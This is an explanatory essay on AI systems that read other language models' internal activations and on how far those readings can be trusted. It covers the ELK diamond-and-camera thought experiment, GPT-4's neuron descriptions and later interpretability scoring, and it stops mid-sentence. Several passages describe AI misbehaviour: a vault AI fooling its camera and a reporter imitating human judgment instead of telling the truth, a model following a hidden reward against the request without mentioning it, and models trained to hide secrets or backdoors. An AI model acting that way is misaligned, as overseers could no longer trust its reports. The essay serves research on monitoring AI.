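# AI systems that read the internal states of language models, and how far their readings can be trusted

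## Activations, and what it means to read them

A large language model is a program that continues text. Chatbots such as Anthropic's Claude run on these models. To produce output from the text it is given, the model computes with long lists of numbers called activations, which nobody can read directly. Since 2023, researchers have tried to get other language models, often copies of the same one, to describe these activations in words. A model that does this is a reader, and the model whose activations it describes is the target model.

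The people who build AI systems to read other models' internal states are guarded about whether the readings are true. Two recent designs are Activation Oracles, which answer questions about activations, and natural language autoencoders, which turn activations into text and back. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) report in *Activation Oracles* that their reader often guesses wrong, and that it frequently answers even when its confidence is low, because it wasn't trained to express uncertainty. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) lists hallucinations, vagueness and "a lack of verifiable faithfulness" among the faults of current Activation Oracles. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, found that their reader makes false claims about the target model's input text at a substantial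 rate. Yet Karvonen's and Fraser-Taliente's teams keep building readers because they also found that theirs could bring out information that the input text did not contain.

### From text to numbers

A model first cuts text into tokens, which are words, pieces of words or special characters, and replaces each token with a list of numbers from a table. These lists pass through a stack of layers. GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, has 96 layers.

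Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, describe what happens in the stack as a running sum. Each token has its own sum, the residual stream. A layer reads from the stream, computes something, and adds the result back in. After n layers the stream for a given token holds

h = e + o₁ + o₂ + … + oₙ

where e is the list the token started with and o₁, o₂ and so on are what the successive layers added. Whatever a layer writes stays in the stream unless a later layer removes it. Part of each layer, the attention part, copies information from the stream of one token into the stream of another, so by the end of a sentence the stream for the last word can carry a good deal about all the earlier ones. The rest of the layer works on each token separately. At the top of the stack the model converts the last token's list into a probability for every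 token in its vocabulary, picks one, appends it to the text and begins again.

An activation is the list of numbers in the stream at one layer for one token. The list has hundreds of numbers in a small model and can have tens of thousands in a large one. In a model with 96 layers and 10,000 numbers per activation, a single token produces 960,000 numbers, and a conversation of a thousand tokens produces 960 million.

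The individual numbers also need not mean anything on their own. Elhage and colleagues point out that rotating the whole residual stream, along with everything that reads from it and writes to it, would leave the model's behavior unchanged. So we have no reason to expect the 512th number, for example, to stand for Texas. If anything stands for Texas, it will be a direction, meaning a pattern across the whole list. Researchers also suspect that models represent more concepts than the list has entries, in which case the patterns must overlap, which they call superposition.

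### The older tools

Researchers had ways of getting at activations before they turned to readers, and they still use them, partly to check what readers write.

The logit lens takes the model's last step, which converts an activation into probabilities for the next token, and applies it to an activation from a middle layer. The result is a ranking of tokens, roughly what the model would predict if it had to stop at that layer. Repeating this for each layer in order shows how the prediction develops. In some models the results for early layers are unintelligible, so a variant called the tuned lens adds a learned correction for each layer. Both methods produce a weighted list of tokens, which can express "Austin" but is poorly suited to a thought like "the user is probably not a native speaker of English".

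A probe is a small classifier, usually linear, that learns to detect one property from activations. To build one for Texas, a researcher would collect activations from texts about Texas and from texts about other places, label them, and fit a list of weights w so that the weighted sum w·h is high for Texas and low for everywhere else. Denamganaï (2026) notes in *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* that a probe gives a score, whereas a reader gives text. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues grant that a simple linear operation presumably has less capacity than a reader to produce information that the activation does not contain. But a researcher has to choose the property beforehand and find labelled examples of it, and a linear probe may miss information that the model stores nonlinearly. A high score also shows only that the information is present, not that the model uses it.

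Sparse autoencoders do without the labels, at least to begin with. A sparse autoencoder is a network that rewrites an activation as a sum of a few directions drawn from a large learned set:

h ≈ a₁d₁ + a₂d₂ + a₃d₃ + …

with almost all of the a's equal to zero. The directions are its features. An October 2023 paper in Anthropic's *Transformer Circuits Thread* used such a network to extract a large number of interpretable features from a model with a single layer. The names come afterwards: a person or another model looks at the passages where a feature is most active and writes down what they have in common. Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, stress that the training rewards only an accurate sum. The network would score just as well if none of its directions meant anything to a person. Nor does the learned set necessarily cover every concept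 that an investigator cares about.

Unlike these tools, steering changes the target model's activations as it runs. A researcher picks a direction v and adds it to the stream at strength α, so that h becomes h + αv. The direction often comes from running the model on two prompts that differ in one respect and subtracting one activation from the other. If v represents Texas, the output should drift towards Texas as α increases. Choosing α can take trial and error. Karvonen and colleagues describe an earlier auditing method whose users tune the strength over about 100 sampled runs, because the method works best when the model is close to incoherent.

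### The capital of the state containing Dallas

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) gave Claude 3.5 Haiku, a lightweight Anthropic model, the words "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", and the model continued with "Austin". A person would work this out in two steps, from Dallas to Texas and from Texas to Austin. The model might have taken the same two steps across its layers, or it might have memorised the ending of a similar sentence during training, and the answer would be the same either way.

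A reader might make three claims about this episode. "The text mentions Dallas" is a claim about the input, and anyone can check it by looking at the prompt. "This activation encodes Texas" is a claim about the model's state. The word Texas does not occur in the prompt, so the evidence has to come from the activation, for example through a probe. "The model uses Texas to reach Austin" is a claim about the process. It needs further evidence, because an activation could encode Texas while the model produced the answer from a memorised phrase, without using Texas. Denamganaï divides the claims in the same way and observes that only those about the input can be settled from the transcript. People who monitor AI systems mostly want to know about the process, such as what a model plans or intends.

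To study the process, Lindsey and colleagues built a substitute for the target model in which 30 million features replace part of the original. They then traced which features contributed to which on this one prompt. In the resulting diagram, called an attribution graph, features for Dallas feed into features for Texas, which combine with features for "capital" to promote the word Austin. They also found "shortcut" reasoning running alongside these two steps.

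The graph describes a substitute model, so the team treats it as a hypothesis about the original. They tested it by intervening in Haiku itself, and they fixed the names and groupings of the features before measuring any effects. When they suppressed the Dallas features, the Texas features and the features promoting Austin weakened, while the features for saying a capital changed little. The model then named other state capitals. When they suppressed the features for saying a capital, the model produced completions that were not capitals.

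Next they ran the same analysis on a prompt with Oakland in place of Dallas, which gave them a set of features for California. They went back to the Dallas prompt, suppressed the Texas features and switched on the California ones. The model answered "Sacramento", even though the prompt still had Dallas in it.

If Haiku had only been reciting a memorised sentence, the answer should have stayed Austin when the Texas features were swapped for California ones. The swap alone may not settle the matter, because a strong enough push towards California might produce Sacramento even in a model that had never gone through Texas. The suppression experiments partly address this worry, because the push towards Austin weakened along with the Texas features, and nothing had been injected. The swaps that needed a stronger injection also were those where the new features did not represent a US state, as one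 would expect if that part of the computation works with states.

Šekrst and Geld treat the Dallas experiment as the best available standard for checking an explanation, with the reservation that the features the team manipulated belong to the substitute. But "Sacramento" came from the original model, and if the substitute misrepresented the original, the effects it predicted would tend not to appear. The check therefore has some independence from the explanation it tests, which seems to be about as much as anyone can currently get.

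A description is plausible if it fits what a person can see, and faithful if it is true of the target model's state or computation. "The model works out that Dallas is in Texas and then recalls the capital of Texas" was plausible before anyone ran an experiment, and it would have been equally plausible if the model had memorised the sentence. The interventions give grounds for calling the description faithful, but only in part, because it leaves out the shortcut.

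Suppose a reader receives an activation from the end of this prompt and writes "Texas". It may have found Texas in the activation. But the reader is also a language model and learned in training where Dallas is, so it could write the same word by picking up Dallas from the activation and inferring Texas itself. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues' greatest worry about their own reader is that it could "perform inference beyond what the activation encodes".

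### Why researchers want AI readers anyway

Relying on interventions alone, without readers, would take a lot of work and explain only part of what a model does. Lindsey and colleagues say that their graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, that the published examples are the successes, and that even these capture a small fraction of what the model is doing. Each graph also takes a great deal of human work, as Šekrst and Geld point out, and people use a commercial model billions of times a day. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) acknowledges that the outputs of the company's older tools, including sparse autoencoders and attribution graphs, still need trained researchers to interpret them.

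A reader produces ordinary English, so people without specialist training can follow its output, and other programs can search and summarise it across far more activations than a team could inspect by hand. It can also bring up things nobody thought to build a probe for. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues value their reader mostly for this, as a source of hypotheses that they then test by other means.

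The reasoning a target model writes out before answering can be incomplete, though reading it, or just asking the model, would be simpler still. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues asked Claude Opus 4.6, an Anthropic model from 2026, for a random odd number between 0 and 100, and it always gave an odd one. When they added a line of code to its instructions that granted a small reward for even numbers, it almost always gave an even number, against the request, and never mentioned the reward. Small changes to the prompt alter this result, and the team reports that it does not seem to replicate on the public version of the model. The experiment is decent evidence that a model's written account can omit what drove the answer, but it doesn't show how often this happens.

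A reader works from the activations, so it could in principle detect the reward even when the model's text doesn't mention it. Whether it would report the reward depends on what the reader's training rewarded.

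## A thought experiment on why a trained reader might not tell the truth

To train a reader, researchers need a way to score its answers, and the obvious one is to ask it questions that people can already answer. In *Eliciting latent knowledge*, Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) explained how this could go wrong, about two years before researchers began to use language models as readers. They wrote for the Alignment Research Center, which studies how to keep very capable AI systems honest and safe. The title is also their name for the problem of getting a model to report things it knows when its ordinary outputs don't show them. They ran no experiments and based their argument on an imaginary building with a diamond in it.

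### The diamond and the camera

The SmartVault is a building full of sensors and machinery that can work together in complicated ways to stop a robber. Its owner can watch the room through a camera but can't operate the machinery, so an AI system does. The system's core is a predictor, a model that takes what the camera has shown so far and a possible sequence of actions, and outputs the video the camera would show next. People rate some of these predicted videos, another model learns to predict their ratings, and the system searches for actions whose predicted video would get a high rating.

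People can understand some of the plans this search finds, but many are far too complicated, and people can judge those only by the video. A video of the diamond on its pedestal gets a good rating whether or not the diamond is there. The search could therefore settle on a plan in which someone swaps the diamond for a fake, or tampers with the camera so that it keeps showing a diamond. This could happen without the system wanting to deceive anyone, because it searches only for plans that produce good-looking videos.

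Extra cameras would help, and Christiano and colleagues support adding them. But they don't want to depend on cameras, because a sophisticated enough plan might get past them all and because they want to avoid an arms race with their own security system.

Suppose the predictor correctly predicts that the camera will keep showing a diamond after a robber has tampered with it. The predictor could hardly get the video right unless its internal state reflected the tampering. In that sense, it "knows" about the theft. Christiano and colleagues have no formal definition of knowledge and rely on human judgment to decide whether a predictor knows something, but they consider only cases with little room for dispute. The question has to concern a plain fact, such as whether the diamond is in the room, and the predictor's success has to depend on that fact.

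To question the predictor, people attach a second output to it, called the reporter, which uses the predictor's internal state to answer questions in words. If the answer to "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?" is no, they can reject the plan without understanding how the theft would have worked. Here the predictor is the target model, and the reporter is its reader.

### Two reporters with the same score

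People can't reliably answer questions about plans they can't follow, so Christiano and colleagues start with easy cases, in which a weak AI runs the vault and any tampering it attempts is obvious on the video. People watch the video and answer questions, and training adjusts the reporter until its answers match theirs. The researchers hope the reporter will still give true answers in harder cases. They find this plausible at first sight because the predictor already represents what is happening, and the most natural way to answer may be to put that into words.

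A direct translator is a reporter that finds the part of the predictor's state that tracks the diamond and converts it into human terms. For instance, the predictor might store what is at each point in space, while people think in terms of "in the vault" or "in the robber's pack". The translator would go through the points, find the diamond, and give the phrase that matches its position.

A human simulator uses the predictor's state only to recover the video and the actions. It then works out what a person who saw them would conclude and gives that as its answer. The answer doesn't depend on whatever else the state contains about the real diamond.

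Write z for the predictor's internal state and v for what people get to see, meaning the video and the actions. The direct translator's answer is some function T(z), and the human simulator's answer is H(v). The people who label the training examples also answer H(v), since they have nothing else to go on. If R is the reporter's answer, training tries to minimise

L = Σ d(R, H(v))

where the sum runs over the training examples, and d is zero when two answers agree and positive when they differ. The human simulator scores a perfect zero by construction. The direct translator also scores zero as long as the people and the predictor are both right, because then T(z) and H(v) are the same answer.

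| What happens to the diamond | People's answer to "Is it there?" | Direct translator | Human simulator |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nobody touches it | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A robber takes it in full view of the camera | No | No | No |
| A robber takes it and makes the camera show it in place | Yes | No | Yes |

The training examples are all like the top two rows. A million more of them would add zero to both scores, so they wouldn't favour either reporter. Only examples like the bottom row could separate the two, but people would label those "yes", and training would penalise the direct translator for correctly answering "no". So more labels from people who see only the video either make no difference or favour the human simulator.

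The thought experiment doesn't show that training would produce a human simulator, and Christiano and colleagues say it isn't obvious which of the two reporters would emerge. In their method, a builder proposes a way of training and a breaker looks for any conceivable situation where it fails. One such situation is enough to defeat the proposal. They chose this strict standard because they fear that methods that work on present systems could break down soon after AI surpasses people, with little warning. The standard is good for finding out what a training method guarantees, but not for estimating how often it would fail. For actual readers, the lesson is only that a high score on questions people can answer fits both kinds of reporter equally well, so it can't be evidence for one over the other.

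Readers that learn from questions and answers have a similar problem. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues point out that researchers can train such readers only where they have another way of knowing what an activation contains, for example because they wrote it into the target model's instructions. In all other cases the reader has to generalise. Denamganaï extends the point to testing, arguing that researchers who label a description of an activation true or false have either solved the problem of eliciting latent knowledge or assumed it away. Even when researchers planted the answer in the model themselves, they have to assume that the model took it in as they intended.

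The vault is imaginary, but there is some evidence that real models hold knowledge that their outputs don't reliably express. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) cites work from 2022 in which language models could estimate whether their answers were likely to be correct, and other work from that year in which probes recovered truth-related information from activations without labels saying which statements were true. *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) includes a test of whether a reader can recover such knowledge. The test uses English essays by writers with nine native languages, and measures whether the reader can recover the writer's native language from the activations. To check that the knowledge is latent, the researchers also asked the target model, a small open one called Qwen3-8B, for the writer's native language directly, in 32 phrasings.

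### Two remedies and their counterexamples

Christiano and colleagues try to fix the reporter by changing who labels the examples. A trusted person operates the vault, tries to fool other people who are watching, and then supplies the labels. Suppose the camera's software has a hundred weaknesses that a person could think of. The operator thinks of numbers 7, 9 and 42 and exploits number 9. An observer thinks of 12, 17 and 90, sees no sign of them, and concludes that nothing is wrong. A reporter that imitates the observer now gets the wrong answer, while the direct translator gets the right one.

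But training could also produce a reporter that imitates a much more thorough observer, one who checks for all hundred weaknesses. The operator's plan came from human ideas, so a patient enough person could detect it. In training, this reporter would be wrong only where the predictor had missed the tampering. The direct translator would be wrong in the same cases, so the two would again score equally. Later, the vault's AI might exploit something that no person knows about, such as a physical effect in transistors that corrupts the camera's memory under conditions that look harmless. The thorough imitator would then report that the diamond was safe, while the direct translator would report the theft. A reporter that catches everything a very careful person could catch would be useful in practice, but it wouldn't give people information that only the predictor has.

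Another remedy is to penalise complicated reporters without changing the data. A reporter that simulates a person needs a full model of how people understand the world, while one that translates the predictor's state needs only a rule for finding each human concept in it. Training that favours simpler reporters should therefore produce the translator. The translator's advantage should grow if the reporter has to answer only one kind of question, such as where the diamonds are, because the translator then needs just a few rules and the simulator still needs the full model.

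The translator's rules may get longer as the predictor grows, but a model of a person stays the same size. Successive predictors might represent a room as rigid bodies, then as molecules, then as atoms, then as fields. The rule for translating the predictor's state into "there are three people in the room" would get longer each time. It could eventually become longer than a full model of a person, and the penalty would then favour the human simulator. Christiano and colleagues admit that this example is unrealistic and couldn't continue indefinitely, but they think other mismatches between human and machine concepts could have the same effect. They are undecided about large language models, which may mostly use the concepts people use, or may do some of their thinking in ways that are alien to people and have no short explanation.

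They are more hopeful about penalising computing time, since the translator can reuse work that the predictor has already done. They found a possible counterexample but couldn't rule out that a clever choice of training data would get around it. Christiano put the chance that a solution exists even for the worst case at perhaps 50%. Early in 2022 the Alignment Research Center invited proposals from outside, and its *ELK prize results* reports 197 submissions and $274,000 in awards. Most of the submissions explored approaches that the organisation had already considered, and it published counterexamples to the main families of proposals.

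### A reader that is a copy of its target

The reporter in the vault goes wrong because of what its training rewards. AI readers raise a further worry because each is itself a large network that nobody can read. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues call their own reader a black box and say they can't tell which part of an activation led it to a given description. Their reader also starts out as a copy of the target model, so an investigator who uses it because they don't trust the target's own statements is relying on a model derived from the target.

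The copy might inherit the original model's inability to describe some of its own internal states. For example, a model with a backdoor, a hidden trigger that changes its behaviour, may be unable to put the trigger into words even when other techniques can detect it in the activations. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues are unsure whether their reader would pick up safety-relevant information of this sort. They say this limitation doesn't appear to have been a barrier in their audits so far, though an omission is hard to notice unless someone already knows what is missing.

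The reader might also inherit a disposition to conceal, but the early evidence is encouraging. Karvonen and colleagues applied their reader to a model that had learned to give hints about a secret word without ever stating it, and the reader recovered secret words. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues started a reader from a model that other researchers had trained to pursue a hidden objective without disclosing it, and the reader's descriptions still included the objective. So a copy can reveal what its original was trained to hide. In both cases, however, researchers had given the model a particular secret and trained it to keep that secret from users. A model that had developed a general habit of concealment might be harder to read.

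Chris Olah, a researcher known for taking networks apart piece by piece, had reservations about automating this work before most of these readers existed. In *Interpretability Dreams*, Olah (2023) sees a significant chance that AI will be very important for interpretability, the study of what goes on inside models, because AI seems to be improving exponentially and interpretability may need AI to keep up. He would still prefer interpretability that people can do themselves, if at all possible. He admits that this is partly a matter of taste, like the discomfort many people feel about the four color theorem, which computers proved in a way that people can't understand. But he also asks whether anyone should trust the model that does the auditing.

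Olah doesn't think this objection is insurmountable, but he worries that many ways around it would make interpretability more likely to fail when other approaches to safety fail. Suppose two checks each miss a dangerous model 10% of the time. If their failures are independent, both miss it 1% of the time. If the same weakness causes both failures, both could miss it close to 10% of the time, and the second check would add almost nothing. A reader that shared all of its target's faults would be a second check of this kind. Olah suggests a middle ground in which AI speeds up the research and people verify the parts that matter most.

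### How far the replies go

People can't inspect large models by hand nearly as fast as the models run, which is the main reason for building readers. Transluce, an independent research lab, aims to build open tools for understanding AI that scale with the systems they examine. In *Scalable end-to-end interpretability*, Jacob Steinhardt of Transluce proposes training specialised AI assistants on tasks they can do well only by learning about a target model's internal structure. An assistant might have to predict what happens when researchers alter an activation, or find the neurons whose removal stops a given behaviour. It should get better at these tasks with more data and computing power.

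Steinhardt also wants people to have access to what the assistant has learned. In his group's Predictive Concept Decoder, an encoder compresses the target's activations into a short list of concepts, and a separate decoder answers questions about the target using only that list. People can inspect the list too. He suggests that assistants could make claims that people can test, and that training could reward assistants for how well people perform with their help.

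People's need for readers is not evidence that readers tell the truth. The tasks are a better answer to the problem the vault illustrates. When an assistant predicts the effect of an intervention, the target model's behaviour settles whether it was right, so the assistant gains nothing by imitating human opinion. This makes the check independent of the explanation, as Šekrst and Geld think it should be. But it can test only claims that affect something people can observe. An assistant that learned only to predict the vault system's output from its activations would learn to predict the video, which looks the same after the theft. Steinhardt also mentions that another language model could stand in for the person when measuring how much the assistant's answers help, but that would bring back Olah's worry about depending on a model.

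A reader could instead be a weaker model that people have more reason to trust. In a December 2024 talk, *Scalably Understanding AI with AI*, Steinhardt described a cheap set of tools made from open-weight models with 8 billion parameters, which is small by current standards. The tools wrote descriptions of what activates individual neurons, and these were as good as human descriptions or slightly better. A model of that size is presumably less capable of elaborate deception than a frontier model, and researchers can study it freely.

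That helps more with dishonesty than with blind spots. Saying what makes a neuron active is also a narrower job than saying what a frontier model has worked out about its situation. A weak reader may lack the concepts it would need for that, much as the observer in the vault never thought of weakness number 9. Christiano and colleagues discuss a generous version of this idea, in which honest AI assistants help people learn as much as they can. They find that the assistants people could train might still understand less than a model trained to predict well, because such a model may take less computing power to train than one that can explain its predictions. For example, a future model that predicts how proteins fold might take much less computing power than one that can explain why a given protein folds as it does. A copy of the target at least starts with the target's own concepts, so the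 weakness that makes a reader easier to trust may also make it worse at reading.

In the main stage of training a natural language autoencoder, the reader is rewarded when a second model can rebuild the activation from the reader's description. This stage uses no human answers that the reader could learn to imitate. Several entrants in the Alignment Research Center's contest had proposed something similar, most often rewarding a reporter when another model could use its answers to guess the predictor's activations.

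The vault example shows why this is attractive. Suppose two situations produce identical videos, but the diamond is safe in one and a robber has it in the other. The human simulator gives the same answers in both, so only the direct translator's answers can help another model tell the two activations apart. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues similarly argue that their reader "may report honestly even if the target model would have been dishonest", because its training rewards it for encoding the activation comprehensively.

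Before that stage, however, the reader learns to imitate summaries by Claude Opus 4.5, which saw only a passage of text and had to describe what a language model reading it must be "thinking about". Fraser-Taliente and colleagues say that their prompt "deliberately leads the witness". The summaries are guesses about an inner state from visible evidence, close to what the human simulator produces, except that a model does the guessing. The team acknowledges that this step introduces unknown biases, which it didn't study carefully. Later training also penalizes the reader for moving too far from its initial way of writing. Reconstruction can correct a wrong guess only as far as the correction helps to rebuild the activation, and a description may do that without being true.

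The Alignment Research Center raised much the same objection to the proposal in its contest, namely that a reporter's answers could be useful to another model without being true. It still gave prizes to the more careful versions, because it could defeat them only by making a further pessimistic assumption about the world.

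## GPT-4's descriptions of GPT-2 neurons, and the same method on a random network

Steinhardt wants to score AI assistants by what they can predict about a target model. Bills, Cammarata and colleagues at OpenAI had tried a simple version of this in *Language models can explain neurons in language models* (May 2023). They had GPT-4 describe the neurons in GPT-2 XL, an older model with 1.5 billion parameters, and scored each description by how well it predicted what the neuron did.

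A neuron is a single unit in the part of a layer that processes each token separately. It produces one number per token, which is high when the neuron is active. GPT-4 received texts along with only one neuron's activity on each token, and described what that neuron responds to. Its descriptions therefore cover what a part of GPT-2 does in general, not what GPT-2 is computing at a given moment.

### Explain, simulate, score

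*Automated Interpretability* (Atkinson and Feucht, 2024), a set of seminar notes, describes the procedure. The OpenAI team ran GPT-2 on 50,000 texts and picked the 20 that made a given neuron most active. GPT-4 read these and wrote a short description, such as "days of the week". GPT-4 then acted as a simulator, using only the description and some text to predict how active the neuron would be on each token. The score is the correlation between the predicted and the real activity.

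Suppose GPT-4 has described a neuron as responding to days of the week, and the simulator has to predict its activity on a sentence of eight tokens. These numbers are invented:

| Token | Real activity (x) | Predicted activity (y) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The | 0 | 0 |
| shop | 0 | 0 |
| opens | 2 | 0 |
| on | 0 | 0 |
| Monday | 8 | 10 |
| and | 0 | 0 |
| closes | 0 | 0 |
| Friday | 6 | 10 |

The correlation is

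r = Σ(x − x̄)(y − ȳ) / √( Σ(x − x̄)² · Σ(y − ȳ)² )

where x̄ and ȳ are the averages of the two columns, 2 and 2.5. The top of the fraction comes to 100, and the two sums underneath come to 72 and 150, so r = 100/√10,800, or about 0.96. Perfect predictions would score 1, and predictions unrelated to the real activity would score about 0. Correlation ignores scale, so it doesn't matter that the simulator's numbers are generally too high. Missing the weak response to "opens" costs little.

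If the neuron actually responds only to Monday, its activity on "Friday" would be 0, and the description would score about 0.60. But if the sentence ended in "late" instead of "Friday", the text would contain no other day, so the simulator would predict activity only on "Monday" and the description would score 0.97. That is slightly higher than the correct description scored, even though this one would be wrong about six of the seven days.

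Bills and colleagues also used a more demanding score. They replaced the neuron's real activity with the simulator's predictions while GPT-2 was running, and measured how much GPT-2's output probabilities changed. A score of 1 means the output stayed the same, and 0 means the predictions did no better than holding the neuron at its average activity. Calculating this score takes a lot of computing, so the team mostly relied on the correlation, which they found to be a reasonable substitute.

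### Few descriptions scored well

OpenAI's announcement of the work reports that GPT-4 produced descriptions for all 307,200 neurons. Over 1,000 of the descriptions scored at least 0.8, but the "vast majority" scored poorly. In layer 10 the average score was 0.147, measured on a mix of texts that strongly activate the neuron and texts chosen at random. Because GPT-4 described every neuron, a readable description was no sign that it was right, though most of the poor ones could be identified by their scores.

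The poor descriptions may be partly due to the neurons rather than to GPT-4. Many neurons respond to several unrelated things, so no short phrase would fit them. The team therefore searched layer 10 for directions that are easier to describe. They started from a random direction, had GPT-4 describe it, adjusted the direction so that its activity matched the simulator's predictions more closely, and repeated these steps. The resulting directions scored 0.718 on average. This is a large improvement, but the procedure changes the direction to fit the description, so it could produce directions that are easy for GPT-4 to describe but that GPT-2 uses little.

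OpenAI found that most of the well-described neurons were "not very interesting" and that GPT-4's descriptions were worse than human ones. Scores improved with more capable explainers but worsened with larger target models, which is a problem for a method that OpenAI hoped to use on its largest models. The descriptions cover only what makes a neuron active, not how that activity affects the rest of the model. For a neuron that is active on full stops, the description "full stops" would score equally well whether the neuron signals that the next word needs a capital letter or helps to count sentences. OpenAI also warned that even high-scoring descriptions could do very badly on text unlike the texts used to produce them, because they only describe a correlation.

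### A harder test for the best descriptions

In *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023) tested the highest-scoring descriptions. They counted about 1,700 neurons (0.6% of the total) whose descriptions scored at least 0.8, and sampled 300 of them. They took each description to mean that the neuron is active on everything the description covers and on nothing else.

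To test the first half of that claim, they had GPT-3.5 list 20 words or phrases that the description covered and put each into a sentence. To test the second half, they searched a large body of text for passages where the neuron was active and had GPT-3.5 judge whether the description covered them. They checked the test sentences by hand, found over 95% valid, and excluded the wrong and ambiguous ones.

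On average, a neuron was active on only 64% of the examples that its description covered (precision), and the description covered only 50% of the examples on which the neuron was active (recall). The researchers combined these figures into an F1 score, which averaged 0.56. Descriptions paired with random neurons had an F1 score of 0, so GPT-4's descriptions did capture something about the neurons they described.

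One neuron that GPT-4 had described with "days of the week" was active on "Wednesday" but not on "Thursday". Another, described as responding to reflexive pronouns, responded to "themselves" but not to "herself". A third, which GPT-4 had linked to the names of mathematicians, scientists and artists, was active on "Einstein" but not on "Stephen Hawking".

These neurons could still get scores above 0.8 because of how OpenAI chose the texts for scoring. According to Huang and colleagues, each score used ten texts, five that strongly activate the neuron and five at random. Take a neuron that responds only to "2000", and suppose GPT-4 describes it as responding to the years 2000 and 2001. The mistake will lower the score only if "2001" turns up in one of the random texts. If a fraction p of all texts contain it, the chance of this is

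1 − (1 − p)⁵ ≈ 5p

If one text in a thousand contains "2001", the chance that it appears in the texts used for scoring is about 0.5%. In the other 99.5% of cases, the description could get a perfect score despite being half wrong.

Among the 300 sampled descriptions, those that GPT-4 scored higher didn't tend to have higher F1 scores (the correlation was −0.1). But GPT-4 had scored all 300 at least 0.8, and a score that can't rank descriptions within such a narrow range may still separate them from much worse ones. Huang and colleagues didn't test the low-scoring descriptions.

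They also tested whether GPT-2 uses these neurons in the way the descriptions suggest. Suppose the prompt is "The year after 2023 is" and GPT-2 correctly continues with 2024. A researcher can run the model again on the same prompt, but set the neurons for years to the values they had in a run where the prompt said 2000. If those neurons carry the year, the model should now answer 2001. Lindsey and colleagues did a similar test when they swapped Texas for California, but they changed features instead of neurons.

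Huang and colleagues ran such swaps on tasks that included converting units, changing verb tenses and naming capitals. On most of the tasks, choosing neurons by GPT-4's descriptions worked about as well as choosing them at random, though the descriptions did better than chance for numbers. Choosing neurons whose measured activity was high on the relevant words and low on others worked much better on every task. So the layers contained neurons that mattered for these tasks, but the descriptions were little help in finding them.

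The researchers found no task where changing a single neuron altered the model's behaviour in the expected way. Even the best selections needed hundreds of neurons. They concluded that a neuron is probably too small a unit to explain much, so the quality of GPT-4's descriptions is only part of the problem. Even a perfect description of a neuron wouldn't tell anyone much about GPT-2's behaviour if that neuron has almost no effect by itself.

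### Detection and fuzzing

Sparse autoencoder features looked like better units than neurons, because researchers hoped that each feature would respond to one thing. *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins* (2026) recounts how Anthropic applied the same method to its features, using a second language model to write the descriptions and a correlation to score them. The paper adds that people should treat the descriptions only as hypotheses about what the features represent.

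Cost became an obstacle because a sparse autoencoder can have millions of features. In *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2024) used an open model, Llama 3.1 70B, to describe each feature from 40 short texts, at about $200 per million features. Scoring the descriptions was more expensive, since simulating 100,000 features on 100 texts each would have cost about $18,700 with the same model, or $3,600 with a faster simulation method that not every provider's software supports.

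They replaced simulation with simpler questions. In detection, the scorer reads a description and a few texts and picks out the texts that activate the feature. One example is a feature for positions in American football, specifically the tight end. The scorer should pick a sentence about the Patriots tight end Rob Gronkowski and leave out one about the names of months in *The Lord of the Rings*. In fuzzing, some tokens in each text are marked, and the scorer decides whether the marks are in the right places. For the football feature, marking "running backs" is right, but marking "about" is wrong, even in a sentence about offensive line coaches.

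Detection would cost about $590 for the same 100,000 features, and fuzzing about $680. The two scores reveal different mistakes. A description that names the right words but not the contexts in which those words matter can score well on fuzzing but worse on detection. As a check, people rated from one to four how well 81 descriptions fitted the texts. Their ratings had a rank correlation of 0.69 with fuzzing, 0.60 with simulation and 0.59 with detection, so the two cheaper scores matched human ratings about as well as simulation did, or better.

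Paulo and colleagues also tested descriptions on texts that only weakly activate a feature. Descriptions based on the most activating texts were concise and specific but often failed on the weakly activating ones. *Beyond Top Activations* (2025) similarly criticizes evaluations that use only the strongest activity, and uses crowdsourced human labels to compare a neuron's description with its activity over a wider range.

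The "2001" problem remains. Detection includes many texts that don't activate the feature, but if researchers choose them at random, they will rarely include the near misses that would expose an overly broad description. Paulo and colleagues acknowledge that the method for choosing these texts needs more work.

Some features are easier to explain by their effect on the model's output than by the texts that activate them. Paulo and colleagues found one in Gemma 2 9B, an open Google model. The texts that activated it had no simple pattern, but increasing its activity made the model produce words associated with reputation. For such features, the researchers introduced intervention scoring, which measures how much more easily a language model can predict a feature's description after reading text that the target model wrote with the feature turned up. Many features with low fuzzing scores did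 well on this measure. Scores also differed clearly between the features of a trained sparse autoencoder and those of one with random weights, which is some evidence that intervention scoring measures more than the explainer's ability to write a believable phrase.

### The same scores from a network that has learned nothing

A language model's weights are random numbers before training, so a method that reveals what a model has learned should find much less in an untrained network. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (Heap, Lawson and colleagues, 2025) tested whether the usual scores show this difference.

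The researchers used Pythia, a family of open models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. For each size, they trained sparse autoencoders on the activations of the trained model and of three random counterparts. One was the model before training. For the other two, they replaced the trained weights with random numbers that had the same mean and variance, but in one of these they kept the trained model's table for converting tokens into lists of numbers. Llama 3.1 70B then described 100 features from each sparse autoencoder and took the fuzzing test on its own descriptions.

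The fuzzing scores for the trained and random networks overlapped in the largest Pythia model. The gap was wider in the smallest model, where the random versions scored relatively low. This may explain why the scores did separate a trained network from a random one in Anthropic's October 2023 paper, which used a one-layer model.

Heap and colleagues ran another control in which they expected the method to fail. They fed the trained model a new list of random numbers for every token, so a word never had the same list twice. The scores fell to about the level of guessing. This shows that Llama was not passing every description regardless of the data, so the high scores for the random networks need another explanation.

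A likely one is that text already has a structure that random weights don't destroy. The word "tasks" enters the network as the same list of numbers each time. A random layer scrambles that list, but it scrambles it in the same way each time, so "tasks" still has its own direction, and a sparse autoencoder can find it. In symbols, suppose a token's list is
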